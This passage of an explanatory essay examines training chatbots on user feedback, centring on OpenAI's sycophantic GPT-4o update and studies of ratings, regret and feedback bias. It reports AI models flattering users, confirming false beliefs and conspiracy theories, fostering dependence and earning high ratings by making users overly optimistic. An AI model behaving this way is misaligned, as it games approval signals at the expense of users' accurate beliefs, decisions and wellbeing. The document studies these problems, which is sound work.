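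The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. During the last stage of training, a model's score for each answer combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Before the release, the model generally did well in offline tests, which score its answers to a fixed set of messages, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

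The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that users in A/B tests preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with the employees' account unless the company did not count that discussion as testing.

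Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on the same kind of feedback used to train the update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. A model trained to please users in the moment would probably do well on such a test whether or not its advice was good.

### The suspected cause

OpenAI was less sure why the update had gone wrong. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer, more cautious account, published on May 2, gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy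 worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this even if the main one still favors honesty. Suppose training combines two scores, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

total = w × main score + (1 − w) × thumbs score

A user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, and it answered that the idea "has potential". Suppose an honest reply to this question gets a main score of 3 and a thumbs score of 1, while a flattering one gets 1.5 and 4. If w, the weight on the main score, is 0.9, the honest reply scores higher, at 2.8 to 1.75. If w is 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, at 2.5 to 2.2. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the thumbs score has more than a third of the weight. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

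According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside OpenAI traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But neither of OpenAI's accounts reports training the same model again without the thumbs signal, which would settle whether that signal caused the problem.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which suggests that the late-March version OpenAI restored had the problem too. A signal added in April can't explain sycophancy in March. However, OpenAI's first account describes thumbs data as a normal part of its training, so the March version may have learned from such data in some other way.

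### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics looked good, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users. In its first account, the company had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to make GPT-5, released that August, less sycophantic. On an offline test, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These figures could overstate the improvement if OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing.

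OpenAI released an update in October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI continued to learn from users. It kept training GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a request, on signals such as which responses users preferred. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

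### How a small preference for agreement grows

Training can make a model more sycophantic even if users don't reward flattery every time. It is enough that agreeable answers score somewhat higher on average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, which links the change in a model's behavior to a covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. For a small amount of training,

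change in average agreement ≈ covariance of agreement and reward ÷ λ

where λ is again the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and these score 0.2 points higher than the rest. The covariance is 0.05, so with a penalty of 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to about 55%. With a weaker penalty the change can be much larger, as in the earlier example of short and thorough answers.

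Replacing users with paid raters would not remove this tendency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a 2023 analysis of existing human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

### Before and after the outcome

A person who rates advice at the end of a chat has to predict how well it will work. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbots were discussed earlier, point out that the chatbot can influence this prediction, so it can earn a high rating either by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic. The second strategy stops working if the user rates the advice after learning the outcome.

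They tested this with 200 people on Prolific. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants had to find a product with a certain feature. They questioned the chatbot about three options, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret. They scored each participant's benefit as −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

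| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after an outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the chatbots were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no detectable connection with how well they did. But a language model supplied the training ratings, nobody spent their own money, and the "outcome" was information that people received within the same session. The study therefore shows what happens when people discover a factual error, which is simpler than coming to regret a decision over months.

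Real conversations show a similar conflict. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could lead them to believe false things, hand their moral judgments to the AI or let it make personal decisions for them. The pattern held across topics, but the comparison isn't an experiment, and people who confide in a chatbot may be more likely to give a thumbs-up anyway.

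In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found some users who later regretted following the AI. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted. The researchers' summary, which paraphrases the conversations to protect privacy, describes these users wishing they had trusted their own intuition. But in another group of about 50, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and most still believed them. If asked again a month later, those users might have given the AI another thumbs-up.

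Sycophancy can affect the later judgment as well as the first one, because someone who doesn't apologize after a sycophantic conversation may never learn that an apology would have worked. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

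Continued use is not a reliable sign of later approval either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

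Some people knowingly value validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found posts about ChatGPT in which some users blamed its constant agreement for isolating people from their friends, while others used it as an accessible form of therapy. A developer that treats every preference for validation as an error replaces what users want with its own view of what they would want on reflection.

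### Most users say nothing

Few messages in ordinary chats evaluate the previous answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The balance may be different for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which take less effort than writing a sentence. But a click also contains less information, since a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, too long or unwelcome.

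People who react to a reply may not be representative of those who don't. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a flattering reply, and half of them like it. Of the 500 who like it, 4% are delighted enough to click thumbs-up, while only 1% of the other 500 click thumbs-down. That makes 20 clicks against 5, or 80% approval. An honest reply pleases 700 people in 1,000, but only 2% of them click thumbs-up, and 2% of the other 300 click thumbs-down. That makes 14 clicks against 6, or 70% approval. The reply that fewer people like gets the better score, and collecting more clicks at the same rates would not correct this.

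Peng and colleagues tried to get more feedback from the majority of users who give none explicitly by treating relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. That is reasonable when someone wants to know more, but a person may also ask because the first answer was unclear. The assumption is risky with a sycophantic model, which may prompt those questions itself. One of the tone team's complaints about the April update was that the model did too much to keep conversations going.

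Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers corrected about 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 labels, or 0.3%. Their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases without the correction and 90.4% with it. But the correction made the model worse on harmless requests, where it correctly preferred a helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

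### Chats that someone else might read

Using a chatbot at home does not guarantee privacy. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a chatbot account with family, friends, coworkers or strangers, and interviewed 36. Most users of a shared account can open one another's conversations, and 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted doing so.

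Knowing this, people changed what they wrote. Some used more formal language or avoided personal subjects, and one wanted a fortune reading but didn't want to enter a birth date. Others deleted conversations afterward or opened a separate free account for private questions. A few wrote for their audience instead, including one who polished the English in practice sessions to look better to colleagues.

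A developer who learned from these accounts would see too few worries and too much politeness, and might also mistake several people for one, since respondents reported an average of about three users per account. The study relied on people's memories and recruited some of them through acquaintances, so it can't show how common self-censorship is or how much it changes the data.

These users feared being seen by people they knew. Some found it easier to share with strangers, which suggests that a distant company reading the chats might inhibit them less than a sibling would. No published study seems to have compared similar chatbot users who do and don't know that a company may train on their conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) explains that WildChat's users received free access in exchange for sharing their logs, so WildChat can't provide this comparison. Another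 large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from people who visited a website to evaluate models, so their questions include more tests and odd cases.

The closest evidence is the consent experiment described earlier, in which most ultimatum game players agreed to AI training without reading about it and then played much as usual. If chatbot users behave the same way, privacy notices will change only the conversations of the few who read them. Where people can opt out of training, some of those readers will, and their conversations will be missing from the data.

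### Users and paid raters compared

Reward models trained on user feedback can compete with conventional ones. The table shows the percentage of correct choices made by Peng and colleagues' larger model, trained on WildChat, and by eight reward models that other developers trained mostly on preference pairs.

| Test | Trained on user feedback | Range of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a general test | 86.0 | 84.8 to 95.1 |
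| RM-Bench (hard), where style can mislead | 69.7 | 42.1 to 62.8 |
| PPE, agreement with human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2 to 64.6 |

The result on misleading style is surprising after the GPT-4o episode. Peng and colleagues attribute it to users objecting to long, wrong answers. Their data came largely from written corrections, which, unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, point out specific mistakes. The quality of feedback from ordinary use may therefore depend on which kind the developer collects.

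But other differences confound this comparison of users with paid raters. The reward models started from different language models and were trained by different methods, and another AI interpreted the users' messages. The most relevant comparison used two equally large sets of user feedback, one from ten times as many people as the other. Feedback from the larger group produced better reward models, which is an argument for using feedback from users rather than from a small team of raters.

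The two sources differ in several other ways:

| | Paid raters | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | People who take on rating work | Users who choose to click or complain |
| Stakes | Their pay and future work | Their own problem |
| Context | Often a stranger's request, with little background | Their own situation, most of it unrecorded |
| Honesty | May guess what a reviewer wants | No reviewer to satisfy, but may hide topics from other readers |
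| Time to reflect | Often a deadline, which the developer could extend | No deadline, but many react before acting on the answer |
| Ease of manipulation | Developers can check their work, though some accounts change hands | Anyone can click, alone or as part of a campaign |

Users know better than raters whether an answer fits their lives, but they are also the people being flattered. A rater reading a stranger's business plan has less reason to enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and so can judge flattery more easily than the user who wrote the plan. The same distance makes it harder for a rater to judge whether advice to a grieving person was kind.

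Manipulation is easier when most users don't rate answers. If an ordinary user rates one answer in 100, someone who rates every answer counts as much as 100 ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which studies the side-by-side choices that ChatGPT sometimes offers, proposes estimating the quality of users' choices and filtering out poor ones. This could catch careless clicking, but it would help less with users who pay attention and sincerely prefer flattery.

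### Mixing the two, and testing the mixture

The best argument for mixing the sources is that each can supply what the other lacks. Users' complaints can show a developer which problems occur in real life, including ones nobody thought to put in the guidelines. Paid raters can then take the time to check the facts in a sample of those conversations. WildReward does a small version of this when it corrects unfair complaints about refusals, with an AI as the checker.

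Adding the two scores together is less safe. Opposite biases may partly cancel, but a preference for agreement that users and raters share will remain under any weighting. OpenAI was already using a mixture of signals in April 2025, and it attributes the problem to a shift in their balance.

A fair comparison of users and paid raters would start with the same conversations. The developer would randomly give users one of two replies and ask a random sample for ratings, so that the results didn't depend on who chose to give feedback. Paid raters would judge the same replies, some with a deadline and some without. A few users would also be paid to rate strangers' conversations, which would help separate the effect of who the raters are from the effect of the task.

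The developer would then train identical reward models on equal numbers of labels from each source and test which one better predicted outcomes. The outcome of a purchase or a computer repair is easy to check. For advice about a quarrel, the researchers would have to ask the user again after weeks or months, and preferably the other person in the quarrel too, because the chatbot may have changed the user's mind about who was right. They would also have to find people who had stopped using the chatbot, since its on-screen buttons can't collect their opinions.
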